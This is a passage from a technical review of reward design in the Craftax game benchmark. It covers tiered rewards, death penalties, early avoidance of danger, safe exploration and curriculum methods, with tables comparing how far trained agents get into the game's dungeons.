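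Go-Explore, introduced in the 2019 paper, solved this by remembering promising states, returning to them and exploring from there. It averaged more than 59,000 points on Pitfall!, and *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the approach beat human performance on every previously unsolved Atari game. Matthews and colleagues argue that Go-Explore depends on the game being nearly identical each time. Craftax generates a new world for every episode, so an agent can't return to a place it found in an earlier one.

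Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied early avoidance more closely in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. They trained agents to cross a small island on a grid. Reaching the goal earned a reward, and stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty. The agents used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return for each possible action. After early penalties, the estimates were low for every cell, even those far from the water. The agents shuttled between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit.

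When Mani and colleagues told the agent how far each cell was from the water, its estimates fell only for the risky cells and it learned to reach the goal. The original agent had generalized from a few risky cells to the whole island. A Craftax agent could make a similar mistake if early deaths taught it to always avoid the ladder, even late in an episode when it is well equipped and has little left to gain above ground.

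A second experiment used a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen without dropping it. As Mani and colleagues lowered the permitted rate of drops, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at turning it, and at the strictest setting it learned not to move at all. Failures in these experiments carried heavy penalties or strict limits, whereas death in Craftax lowers the reward by at most 0.9. The experiments therefore show that early avoidance can happen, but they provide little evidence of how strong it would be in Craftax.

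An agent may even reject a safe option. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short route, where a guard occasionally appears, and a longer route with a fixed, acceptable cost. An agent trained to avoid risk sometimes took neither route, because it had explored so cautiously that it overestimated the cost of the longer one. An agent that explored more optimistically learned to take the longer route.

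These agents may also have had trouble learning from new evidence when they did collect it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that training a neural network too heavily on its first experiences can permanently damage later learning. The affected agent later collected data good enough to learn from but could not use it, whereas in the hot stove effect the learner lacks the data. The cause of the primacy bias is less certain than its name suggests. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that more recent work puts less emphasis on early experience and more on measurable faults in the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding.

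Resetting the network is one remedy for primacy bias, but Mani and colleagues found that it caused many more failures on the island and barely improved performance. They had more success with a model that predicts how many steps separate the agent from its next failure. In a driving simulator, adding these predictions raised one algorithm's success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced its total penalty for collisions during training by about a quarter.

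*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes an algorithm that permanently rules out an action after a single bad outcome. This suits tasks where any harm is unacceptable. In the example above, the algorithm would reject the gamble after the first loss, however large the prize.

### Which rewards reach a beginner

In the gamble, adding points to every try prevents quitting better than raising the prize does. Raising the prize from 20 to 60 increases the average from 1.1 to 5.1, but 73% of learners still lose three times in a row and quit. Adding 2 points to every try increases the average only to 3.1, but each loss of 1 becomes a gain of 1, so no learner has a reason to quit.

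The reward for entering the dungeon works like the 2 points. The agent receives it on every first visit, however soon it dies. Raising it from 1 to 3 therefore adds 2 points to the average visit. If a beginner kills an orc soldier in one visit out of ten, the same increase in the reward for that kill adds only 0.2.

Training runs on the tiered reward show a similar contrast one floor further down. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) evaluated three PPO agents whose training had stopped early because their choices had become too predictable. Depending on the run, the agents entered the Gnomish Mines in 2.3% to 7.3% of 10,240 episodes. None of them killed a gnome warrior, so raising the reward for that from 3 to 300 would have added nothing to their average total reward. Raising the reward for entering the mines from 3 to 5 would have added between 0.05 and 0.15.

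Naderi and colleagues' results for the diamond show how a reward begins to affect an agent's value estimates. They tested whether the value function gave its highest estimate when a diamond was present and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. Early versions of the agent that had never collected a diamond passed this test unreliably. Results improved as the agent began to collect diamonds, and after ten billion steps the value function passed in 96% of the cases tested.

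## Penalties for damage and death

When a Craftax agent dies, it loses at most 0.9 points for health. It also loses the rewards for every achievement it would have completed later in the episode, which is a much larger loss early on. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models the end of an agent's run as a state where it receives a reward of 0 on every remaining step. An agent that dies therefore loses the return it could still have expected, plus the points for lost health.

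This price falls as the episode goes on. Suppose an agent completes one achievement every 20 steps, at 1 point each, until none remain. With γ = 0.99 and health left aside, dying costs it the following:

| Achievements left | Return lost by dying now |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.89 |
| 5 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 |

The first five achievements lower the penalty by only about a quarter, because discounting had already shrunk the rewards for later ones. Most of the decrease comes with the last few achievements.

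Once the achievements run out, only changes in health remain, and the expected return can drop below zero, which makes dying the better option. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove this for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if no reward is ever negative, but takes such an action as soon as one is available if every reward is negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behavior, because the value of death stays at 0 while every other value falls. A Craftax episode can move from the first case toward the second with no change in the reward rule.

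### Episodes that ended in lava

Naderi and colleagues saw this happen in Craftax-Classic. They trained a PPO agent on the flat reward for 100 billion steps and studied the version saved at 10 billion, when further training was bringing smaller gains. They froze that version and recorded 10,000 new episodes, totaling about 9.4 million steps. The agent completed nearly every achievement in most episodes, but it collected a diamond in only 35.0% of them. It walked into lava in 69.0% of the recorded episodes, and five episodes reached the 10,000-step limit.

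The agent's value estimates had usually fallen close to zero long before that. In the episode described earlier, the diamond was almost the only achievement left for the last 310 steps before the agent found it. Even if the agent were certain to find it, a reward 310 steps away is worth only 0.04 at γ = 0.99. Lava endings were more common in episodes with a diamond (78.0%) than in those without one (64.2%), as expected if agents with less to gain are more likely to quit. But 64.2% is also high, so having an achievement left was often not enough to stop the agent from quitting.

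Naderi and colleagues also looked at the last state of each episode that ended in lava. The value function predicted a negative return in 71.84% of these states. In 99.2%, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below, so it would soon start to lose health. It still had full health in 57.2%. They conclude that the agent ended the episode to avoid the loss of health it predicted.

Some of these deaths may have been accidents, since the predicted return was not negative in the other 28%. It is also harder to judge how unusual these states were because Naderi and colleagues don't report how often ordinary late-game states have a negative predicted return or low supplies. But the reward rule does give the agent a reason to prefer lava.

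### Why staying alive was worth less than nothing

Suppose the agent loses a health point at step D and regains it at a later step U. The two rewards add up to

−0.1γ^(D−1) + 0.1γ^(U−1) = −0.1γ^(D−1) (1 − γ^(U−D))

Losing a health point and regaining it later always has a negative net effect on the discounted return, because γ is below 1 and the gain comes after the loss. At γ = 0.99, measured from the moment of the loss, a point regained 10 steps later reduces the return by 0.010, one regained 100 steps later by 0.063, and one never regained by 0.1. An agent with full health and no achievements left cannot gain health without losing some first, so it can only expect to lose reward from then on.

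Stepping into lava carries no penalty in Craftax-Classic because it ends the episode without first taking away the agent's health points. Suppose a starving agent has full health, will lose one point every 10 steps and will die at step 90. The discounted penalties for those losses total −0.56, while stepping into lava gives 0. If the agent might find a diamond 50 steps from now but will starve whether or not it does, the chance of finding one must be above 93% for staying alive to have a higher expected return than stepping into lava.

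This incentive depends on a small detail of the rules. In the original Crafter, as Hafner describes it, lava kills the player by bringing its health to zero. If lava takes away all remaining health, it costs the starving agent 0.9 at once, which is worse than losing 0.56 by starving. The same holds for any future course of the agent's health. If hₜ is its health after t steps, the health rewards add up to

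0.1 Σₜ₌₀ γᵗ (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) = −0.1h₀ + 0.1(1 − γ) Σₜ₌₁ γᵗ⁻¹hₜ

The last sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the agent dies immediately. Under Crafter's rule, instant death therefore brings the largest possible health penalty, and an agent can never gain by choosing it.

EnvPool's documentation lists lava as a separate way for an episode to end in Craftax-Classic but not in the full game, which has dungeons and tiers. Agents in the full game may therefore not be able to avoid a penalty by ending an episode in lava.

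### A penalty of 2 for dying

To discourage deaths, Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with an extra reward of −2 whenever it died. The penalty applied to deaths in lava but not to episodes that ended at the time limit. The new agent no longer died in lava, and they report that it performed significantly better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. They give the new success rates only in a chart.

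With no penalty, the first agent's logged rates at 10 billion steps were 30.5% for the diamond and 20.3% for the plant. At 100 billion steps, still with no penalty, they were 41.7% and 52.8%. These rates are rough because they probably come from 59 and 36 episodes. All the rates logged at 10 billion steps are multiples of 1/59, and all those at 100 billion are multiples of 1/36.

In the starvation example, the penalty changes the choice as follows:

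| | Step into lava now | Starve by step 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No death penalty | 0 | −0.56 |
| −2 for dying | −2.00 | −1.37 |

The agent dies either way, but discounting shrinks a later penalty, so the agent gains by staying alive longer. Any penalty above about 0.95 would be enough in this example.

Staying alive probably helps the agent most with harvesting the plant. Hafner notes that a sapling may take many hundreds of steps to ripen. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is worth only 0.7% of its original value, so the reward for harvesting gives the agent almost no reason to stay alive. But an agent that stays alive to postpone the penalty for dying will still be there to harvest the plant when it ripens.

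Naderi and colleagues trained each agent once, with the same random seed, so the difference could partly reflect chance. Some of the improvement may also come from the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. The rate fell to zero over 10 billion steps for the agent with the penalty, but over 100 billion for the agent without it, so at 10 billion steps the second rate was still about 90% of its initial value. Park and colleagues' expert agents, which also had a death penalty, did slightly better than Naderi and colleagues' agent without the penalty, but their training differed in other ways too.

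Fixed penalties at the end of a failed run are an older idea. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) subtracts a constant from the reward on any step that ends the episode. It argues that a fatal step usually earns 0, the same as an uneventful step, so the agent can't learn about the danger from the reward. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) leaves the reward unchanged and lowers the value that the algorithm assigns to the time after the episode ends.

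### The same penalty at the top of the ladder

A death penalty applies to every death, including those in the dungeon that an agent needs to risk in order to learn. Suppose an agent goes down the ladder with full health, gets the reward for arriving and is soon killed by an orc. Ignoring the short delay, the visit is worth:

| | Reward of 1 for entering | Reward of 3 for entering |
|---|---|---|
| No death penalty | 0.1 | 2.1 |
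| −2 for dying | −1.9 | 0.1 |

The 2-point penalty cancels the 2 points that the tier adds for the visit, so the agent gains 0.1, the same as under the flat reward that Matthews and colleagues abandoned.

This comparison is a little too harsh on the penalty, because an agent that stays in the overworld will usually die there later. Going down then only brings the penalty forward. If the agent would otherwise die after k steps, the extra cost of dying now is 2(1 − γᵏ), and the descent condition becomes

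wm − c − 2(1 − γᵏ) > S

S is still the return the agent expects in the overworld, not counting the penalty, and the other symbols are as before. For a visit that ends on arrival, going down is the better choice only if S is below these values:

| Steps until the agent would die in the overworld | Reward of 1 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| 100 | −1.17 | 0.83 |
| 300 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
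| Survives to the time limit | −1.90 | 0.10 |

A fatal visit is now worthwhile under the flat reward only if the agent expects to lose reward by staying above ground, but under the tiered reward it can still be worthwhile for an agent that is close to death anyway. An agent that is good at surviving in the overworld has the least reason to go down, although it may also be the best prepared.

The two measures also affect beginners and experts differently. The higher entry reward applies to every first visit, while the penalty removes 2 points only from visits that end in death. An agent that survives nine visits out of ten loses 0.2 points per visit on average and keeps 1.8 of the 2-point increase, but one that always dies loses all of it. The penalty therefore encourages agents to prepare before entering, although it takes the most reward from those that most need practice in the dungeon.

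The conflict is strongest on the first two underground floors, where an agent earns 3 for entering. On deeper floors it earns 5 or 8, which is 4 or 7 more than under the flat reward, so a penalty of 2 does not cancel the increase. But an agent has to get past the first two floors before the larger rewards can affect it.

No experiment described here tests a death penalty and tier weights together. Naderi and colleagues' game had no dungeons, and Matthews and colleagues' reward had no death penalty beyond the health terms. If the only problem is lava, a designer could avoid the conflict by making lava remove all of the agent's remaining health, as in Crafter. The agent could then no longer use lava to end the episode without a penalty, and the penalty for being killed by an orc would stay the same.

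*RLVP* (2026) gives some support to narrow penalties of this kind. In its experiments, penalizing specific destructive actions cut them to a sixth of the level under a reward for outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. The paper recommends four checks before adding a penalty:

- A program can verify the action that triggers it, as opposed to a mere lack of progress.
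- The reward for finishing the task remains the main incentive.
- The agent earns some credit for the acceptable alternative.
- The agent can find that alternative early in training and cannot easily game it.

Stepping into lava easily passes the first check, but death in general does not, because it can follow from a long series of choices, many of them reasonable.

### How large a penalty should be

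Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study how large a penalty must be to make the safest policy the best one, whatever the other rewards are. In their simplest example, the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the losses sooner. The penalty must exceed 2, the total lost by walking to the goal.

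Their general formula, for games without discounting, puts the threshold at

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/C }

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards for a single step. D is the longest an episode can be expected to last from any state, under any policy that eventually ends it. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if actions always have the same result and approaches 0 as the ending depends more on chance. Any penalty larger than the bound calculated from these quantities guarantees that the best policy minimizes the risk of an unsafe ending.

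With rewards between −0.1 and 1, a D of 10,000 and a C of 1, the threshold is −11,000. Crafter would need a far smaller penalty because it rewards each achievement only once, but a penalty of 2 is modest compared with that threshold. It makes death less attractive without ruling out risky choices with large enough rewards.

In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty during training by subtracting the highest value estimate it has seen from the lowest. Larger tier weights raise the highest estimate, so they would also make the penalty larger. Using this method in Craftax could therefore cancel the incentive that the tiers were meant to provide.

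They also tested fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid with a lava cell, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's moves. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones slowed learning. As moves became more random, the agent estimated a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes.

Designers can also revise a reward after seeing how an agent fails. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to do this for an agent searching for diamonds in Minecraft. One part of the system examined a failed attempt, found that the agent had died in lava and made suggestions for revising the reward. A low death rate alone would not prove that a revised reward worked, because the agent might just rarely get near lava.

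### When avoidance is the right lesson

In a simulator, death wastes only training time. The episodes that Naderi and colleagues recorded lasted 944 steps on average, and nearly all ended in death. At that rate, ten billion training steps contain more than ten million deaths. An agent that avoids the dungeon gives up rewards and skills to prevent deaths that do no damage.

A robot that falls may break, and that damage may outweigh any milestone in its training. A death penalty gives limited protection, because the agent normally has to die before it can learn from the penalty. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies this as the basic obstacle in safe exploration research, since the agent has to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. One common solution assumes that the agent always has a safe fallback action.

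*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a fallback of this kind, a separate recovery policy that can take over when the robot is in trouble. It reduced falls during training by factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 on three simulated robots. These figures include falls that occurred while training the recovery policy. But with poor recovery policies on another robot, the method caused about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO and prevented the robot from learning the task. When even one fall is too many, the paper suggests offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data.

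*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) filters the policy's actions and widens the region it explores as its predictions become more certain. On two simulated control tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, but a similar method that ignored safety performed the tasks better.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can learn to avoid fatal states without dying first. The agent stores a few example sequences that lead to a fatal state, and receives a negative intrinsic reward when its own situation starts to resemble them. A threshold controls how close the resemblance must be, and changing it produced a range of behavior that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders. Like the size of a death penalty, the threshold must be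 set so that the agent avoids real danger but not things that merely look dangerous.

Avoiding failure can help an agent do its task. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal and stay there, and gave one version a signal that indicated only whether it had failed. That version survived longer and spent more time at the goal in all 12 tasks. A robot that has fallen over can't stay at its goal, so it must survive to succeed. In Craftax, survival and success conflict at the ladder, because the achievements beyond it carry a higher risk of death.

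If no reward can justify some kinds of damage, it is a mistake to put that damage on the same scale as the rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) makes this point about agents that must obey rules. When rewards have no upper limit, a large enough one can always outweigh the penalty for a violation. The paper's agent therefore estimates violations and reward separately. It first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among them. If death counted as a violation, a Craftax agent built this way would not enter any dungeon that made death even slightly more likely, whether the reward for entering was 3 or 3,000.

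## What the Craftax experiments show

The most direct test of tiers would be to train the same agent in the full game with the tiered reward and with the flat one, then compare how often it enters the dungeon. Matthews and colleagues published no results from their early runs on the flat reward, and none of the later papers discussed below reports training an agent both ways. A run of a billion steps takes about an hour on one graphics processor, so ten runs with each reward would take less than a day.

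*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing tiered rewards, although it weights goals, not rewards. In its Craftax-Classic experiments, a language model plans goals for the agent and gives more weight to those that many later achievements depend on. Without the weights, the planner did not set the diamond as a goal until after 9 million of the run's 10 million steps, which the paper gives as the likely reason for that agent's slow exploration. This suggests that ranking milestones by importance can help, but Craftax-Classic has no dungeon for the agent to avoid.

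The rest of the evidence comes from agents that were, or probably were, trained on the tiered reward. It shows how far they got, but not how much the tiers affected their progress.

### A billion steps on the tiered reward

Matthews and colleagues trained five agents for a billion steps each and repeated every experiment ten times. At five steps per second, roughly the researchers' own playing speed, a person would need more than six years to play a billion steps without a break.

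Two of the agents learned only from the game's reward. One was ordinary PPO, which sees just the current observation, and the other was PPO with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The remaining three added an intrinsic reward to PPO:

- Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another, whose weights are random and never change. The copy is poor for unfamiliar observations, and the agent's bonus is the size of the error.
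- The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) learns to predict how the game will respond to the agent's actions. The agent earns more where the predictions are worse.
- E3B gives a bonus for situations unlike those the agent has already met in the same episode.

PPO soon mastered most of the Basic achievements, with or without memory. All five agents entered the dungeon fairly often. The agent with memory entered it most often, which let it complete more Intermediate achievements and gave it the highest score. None made any progress in the Advanced and Very Advanced tiers, which hold 147 of the 226 points. An agent that completed every Basic and Intermediate achievement would earn 79 points, or 35% of the maximum.

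Matthews and colleagues trained the agent with memory in four runs of ten billion steps each. Training ten times as long barely helped, and the agent still did not reach the Gnomish Mines. As in the shorter runs, its score rose faster near the end of training, and at about the same score. The researchers conclude that this late rise comes from the learning rate schedule, which lowers the rate toward zero over each run. A score that is still climbing after a billion steps is therefore weak evidence that the agent would keep improving.

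None of the intrinsic rewards raised the score, and E3B lowered it significantly. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the achievements already give the agent enough to learn from, so a novelty bonus only distracts it. *SCALAR* later found that RND made almost no difference. PPO entered the dungeon in 86.6% of episodes without the bonus and 87.4% with it, and killed the eight orcs that guard the way to the mines in 1.8% without it and 1.9% with it. Novelty bonuses may also work poorly in Craftax because every episode has a new map, so the agent can always find something unfamiliar without leaving the safe overworld.

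Better measures of novelty may help more. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for reaching states from which the future is hard to predict. They report that it explores Craftax-Classic more widely than earlier methods, without any reward from the game. But exploring more widely may not help agents survive the fights that stop them in the full Craftax game.

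Matthews and colleagues also tried choosing which worlds the agent trained in. Prioritized level replay, which returned to worlds where the agent fell furthest short of what seemed possible, scored better than training on random worlds. Another method also edited the worlds, for example by swapping tiles near the starting point. With one version of this method, the agent reached the Gnomish Mines in 1% of episodes in the edited worlds, but almost never in ordinary ones.

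### Into the dungeon and no further

*SCALAR* gives exact figures for six standard agents. Each trained for a billion steps, and the results are averages over five runs. The PQN algorithm, like DQN, estimates the return for each possible action. The last two rows show SCALAR's own method, which trains skills one at a time.

| Agent | Enters the dungeon | Kills eight orcs | Enters the Gnomish Mines |
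|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 86.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| PPO with RND | 87.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| PPO with recurrent memory | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO with a transformer | 96.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PQN | 77.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| PQN with recurrent memory | 92.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR | 58.4% | 35.0% | 9.1% |
| SCALAR with a transformer | 85.2% | 34.1% | 8.2% |

The agents enter the dungeon in 77% to 97% of episodes, so they are not avoiding it. If they trained on the tiered reward, this is what Matthews and colleagues hoped the tiers would achieve. But something other than the tiers could explain why these results differ from their early experiments.

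The length of training may be one reason agents in the early flat-reward experiments stayed out of the dungeon. Matthews and colleagues also trained agents on the tiered reward for only a million steps, and those agents entered the dungeon only a few times. If the early experiments were short, their agents might have stayed out under either scheme.

The size of the map may also matter. *SCALAR* attributes the high entry rates to the small overworld, where an agent exploring at random often comes across the ladder before it dies. This is a better explanation of how agents find the ladder than of why they use it, because going down requires a particular action, and an agent that had learned to avoid the dungeon could stand on the ladder and choose a different one.

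It is also unclear which reward the six standard agents received. An appendix to *SCALAR* says that they earned equal reward for "all 22 Craftax achievements", in line with the benchmark's standard setup. That description fits Craftax-Classic but not the full game, so it most likely covers only Craftax-Classic, and the agents in the full game probably trained on tiered rewards. If they instead trained on equal rewards, the rates at which they entered the dungeon would be strong evidence that equal rewards do not keep agents out of it.

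Under either reading, the agents' difficulties begin after they enter the dungeon. Ordinary PPO killed eight orcs in only about 2% of the episodes in which it entered. The transformer agent entered more often than any other but killed eight orcs less often than ordinary PPO. An agent can evidently learn to enter the dungeon without learning to fight its way through, and the 3-point reward for entering the mines did not fix this.

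### Neglected zombies and plants

Matthews and colleagues saw their stronger agents kill fewer zombies and spend more time underground, a trade that the tier weights favor. Missing a zombie but entering the dungeon leaves an agent's total unchanged under a flat reward and raises it by 2 points under the tiered one. However, an agent that goes down early has less time to meet zombies whatever the weights are, so the tiers may not have caused the drop in zombie kills.

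Matthews and colleagues found that their highest-scoring agent, PPO with memory, also completely ignored one of the Basic achievements, eating a ripe plant. E3B had a lower score overall but did best at this achievement. The tiers may not be the cause here, even though eating a plant earns only 1 point out of 226.

Results from Craftax-Classic count against that explanation, because eating a plant there earns the same reward as any other achievement. *SCALAR* reports that PPO with memory ate a plant in 0.0% of episodes, compared with 23.9% for PPO without memory. Naderi and colleagues' agent, trained on the same flat reward, also had trouble with the plant.

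A sapling takes about 600 steps to ripen, so discounting shrinks the reward for eating the plant, but that does not fully explain why some agents fail to eat one. The transformer agent in *SCALAR* never did, even though its discount factor of 0.999 preserves 55% of the reward's value over that delay. PQN with memory ate one in 55.3% of episodes with a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks the reward much more.

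*SCALAR* suggests instead that the obstacle is survival. Most of the standard agents' episodes in Craftax-Classic lasted 250 to 500 steps, so the agents usually died before a plant could ripen. Among them, only PQN with memory lived about as long as SCALAR's own agent, which averaged 750 steps and ate a plant in 91.7% of episodes.

### Training one skill at a time

SCALAR trains only the skills that a chosen goal requires and leaves most achievements aside. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes a list of skills, each with the conditions it needs and the result it produces. A planning program puts the skills in order, and PPO trains them one at a time, moving on when the current one succeeds in 30% of attempts. After the first successes at each skill, the language model compares its proposal with what the agent did and corrects any mistakes. For the diamond, its initial estimate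 was 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, which it corrected to 9, 5 and 1.

SCALAR also saves the game state at the point where a new skill can begin, and starts most practice attempts from there. Reaching the dungeon takes around 500 steps, so an agent that always starts from the beginning gets hardly any practice against orcs. Without the saved states, SCALAR killed eight orcs in 11.5% of episodes instead of 35.0%, and reached the mines in 1.3% instead of 9.1%. When the researchers also removed the corrections, it never reached the mines.

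Once in the dungeon, SCALAR killed eight orcs 60% of the time, compared with 2% for ordinary PPO. But it entered the dungeon in only 58.4% of episodes. The paper attributes this to the planner leaving out fights with zombies and skeletons, since an agent can reach the ladder without killing any. The standard agents earned reward for those kills, and the practice later helped them survive. Rewarding every achievement can therefore teach useful skills that a planner would leave out.

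This explanation is plausible, but it is untested because no version of SCALAR practiced fighting above ground. Memory also made a large difference. With a transformer, SCALAR entered the dungeon in 85.2% of episodes, which *SCALAR* attributes to more efficient exploration. That is still 11 percentage points below PPO with a transformer, and lack of combat practice may account for the remaining gap.

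When 99.9% of attempts began from a saved state, the agent did 12 to 18 percentage points better in training than in new games, because it had learned the details of particular maps. Starting 95% or 99% of attempts this way often gave better results.

#### Rewards that follow the agent's progress

In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) have a language model read the game's source code and write short programs. Each program checks whether the agent has completed a skill and lists the skills that must come first. PPO trains the agent only on rewards from these programs, not on the game's rewards, and the researchers do not choose a goal in advance.

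The size of each reward depends on how often the agent succeeds:

r = min( 1/(ρ + ε), 10 )

ρ is the agent's current success rate at the skill, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A skill the agent completes half the time earns a reward of about 2, one it completes a fifth of the time earns about 5, and any skill with a success rate below about 10% earns 10. These difficulty weights are set automatically during training and fall as the agent improves. Above a success rate of 10%, every skill adds about the same amount to the average reward per attempt, since ρ × 1/ρ = 1, so an agent can't make up for neglecting hard skills by repeating easy ones.

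Bornemann and colleagues raised the reward for hard skills instead of having the agent practice them more often. They explain that every attempt at a hard skill also goes through the easier skills it depends on, so the easy ones would get just as much extra practice. A higher reward targets only the hard skill.

In Craftax-Classic, agents trained this way for 100 million steps made iron tools in more than 94% of episodes and found a diamond in 16%. In the full game, training lasted two billion steps and produced about 90 skills, some for the sewers on the third underground floor. One early program for killing orcs sent the agent into the dungeon before it had made a stone sword. The system later found a version in which the agent made the sword first, and the success rate rose significantly.

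Bornemann and colleagues then tested the agent on four sets of tasks, using a language model to plan which skills to use and when. They compared it with an agent that had trained on the game's own tiered reward for two billion steps and then on each set of tasks for another 100 million. The scores combine success rates the same way Crafter's score does.

| Tasks | Trained on CODE-SHARP's skills | Trained on the game's reward, then on the tasks |
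|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 66.5 | 58.1 |
| Dungeon | 87.4 | 77.1 |
| Mines | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| Navigation | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Average | 50.5 | 47.9 |

The agent trained on the game's reward did better in the mines and at navigation. Bornemann and colleagues think this is because that reward explicitly encourages agents to go deeper. None of the other papers comes as close to attributing a measured difference to the tiers. But the two agents also differed in what they practiced and how they chose their next task, and their scores in the mines are close.

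The experiment is more fundamentally limited as evidence about avoidance because Bornemann and colleagues kept the agents' health above a minimum so that episodes would not end early. This removed the danger that Matthews and colleagues' first agents had learned to avoid by staying out of the dungeon.

A third agent, trained only on the test tasks, scored 4.7 in the mines and 0.5 at navigation. Practice on a wide range of milestones affected scores on these tasks far more than whether the rewards came from the game or from CODE-SHARP.

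#### One goal at a time

In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) suggest that Craftax's achievements may be "too sparse or poor signal", since no method has solved the game. The lead author also led the work on Craftax. The researchers replace the achievements with 512 goals, ranging from easy ones, such as standing next to a tree, to hard ones, such as standing next to the final boss.

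The agent pursues one goal at a time, so it cannot earn its reward by collecting wood when the goal is to reach the fifth dungeon floor. This removes the competition between easy and hard milestones that tier weights are meant to correct. The agent pursues only goals it has already reached at least once, perhaps by accident, so it doesn't waste time on ones far out of reach.

An agent that goes looking for iron and finds only coal still learns something about finding coal. The paper's method therefore updates the agent's estimates for all 512 goals after every step, though it runs 34% slower than training on one goal. Used alone, this method improved results on many hard goals but often made the agent worse at easy ones, because a single network had to handle every goal. Adding a second network that concentrates on the current goal solved the problem, and the combination had by far the highest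 average success rate in the full game. The paper measures success on its own goals rather than the game's 226 points, so its results do not show whether this agent would outscore one trained on the tiered rewards.

### The newest scores

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (October 2026) reports some of the most recent results for agents trained in the full game. Its method gives the agent practice tasks that each target one achievement. Many of these tasks start the agent in a new world with equipment and progress from its earlier episodes. Part of the training always takes place in the ordinary game. The paper compares this method with PPO using the same transformer network, and tests both in the ordinary game with its tiered reward.

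| Agent | Training steps | Average return | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 billion | 36.6 | 16.2% |
| Anchor-and-Harvest | 1 billion | 38.7 | 17.1% |
| PPO | 2 billion | 41.9 | 18.5% |
| Anchor-and-Harvest | 2 billion | 46.7 | 20.7% |

The second billion steps added 5.3 points to PPO's score. At two billion steps, the practice tasks added another 4.8. *Dreaming in Code*, in which a language model writes the practice levels, reported 45.9 points with a medium-sized model and 48.6 with a larger one. All of these scores are well below the 79 points available in the two lower tiers. Most of Anchor-and-Harvest's advantage over PPO came from the Intermediate tier, and the deepest floors remained unsolved.

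SCALAR's approach is not the only way to reach the Gnomish Mines. Even the three PPO agents described above whose training had stopped early sometimes got there without a planner or separate training for each skill.

#### The same score with different skills

The same paper compares two sets of practice levels written by a language model. One set followed additional rules about prerequisites. Under one rule, the agent could not practice a skill directly until it had succeeded at each prerequisite in at least 30% of attempts. In the paper's first round of experiments, no agent entered the mines more than 20% of the time, so the rule prevented direct practice of 27 later achievements.

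| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 16.7% | 2.3% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Eat a bat | 15.1% | 0.8% |
| Average return | 44.5 | 44.6 |

The agents without the rules did much better in the mines, yet the average returns were almost identical. Each of the four achievements is worth 3 points, so the agents without the rules earned about 1.4 points more from them per episode. The agents with the rules made up the difference from other rewards. The total return was therefore not a reliable measure of progress into the mines, even with achievements weighted by difficulty.

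The researchers then removed only the rule that kept the agent from starting practice on a floor it had not properly reached. The average return rose by 2.0 points, and success in the mines recovered in all three runs. Success also recovered when they shuffled the list of prerequisites, probably because the new order no longer blocked practice in the mines.

These changes affected what the agent practiced and where it started, but not the tier weights. A gnome warrior was worth 3 points in every case, but the agent's success rate depended heavily on whether it got to practice in the mines. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a lack of practice, rather than too small a reward, holds agents back on the lower floors.

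#### People and language models

People make much faster progress than trained agents. In the team game ALEM, Tessera and colleagues found that the best agents earned 18% of the available reward on the hardest setting after three billion steps of training. Three of the researchers earned 22.1% on the same setting after playing for two hours. By then they had used only 455 of the 10,000 steps, and none of their characters had died.

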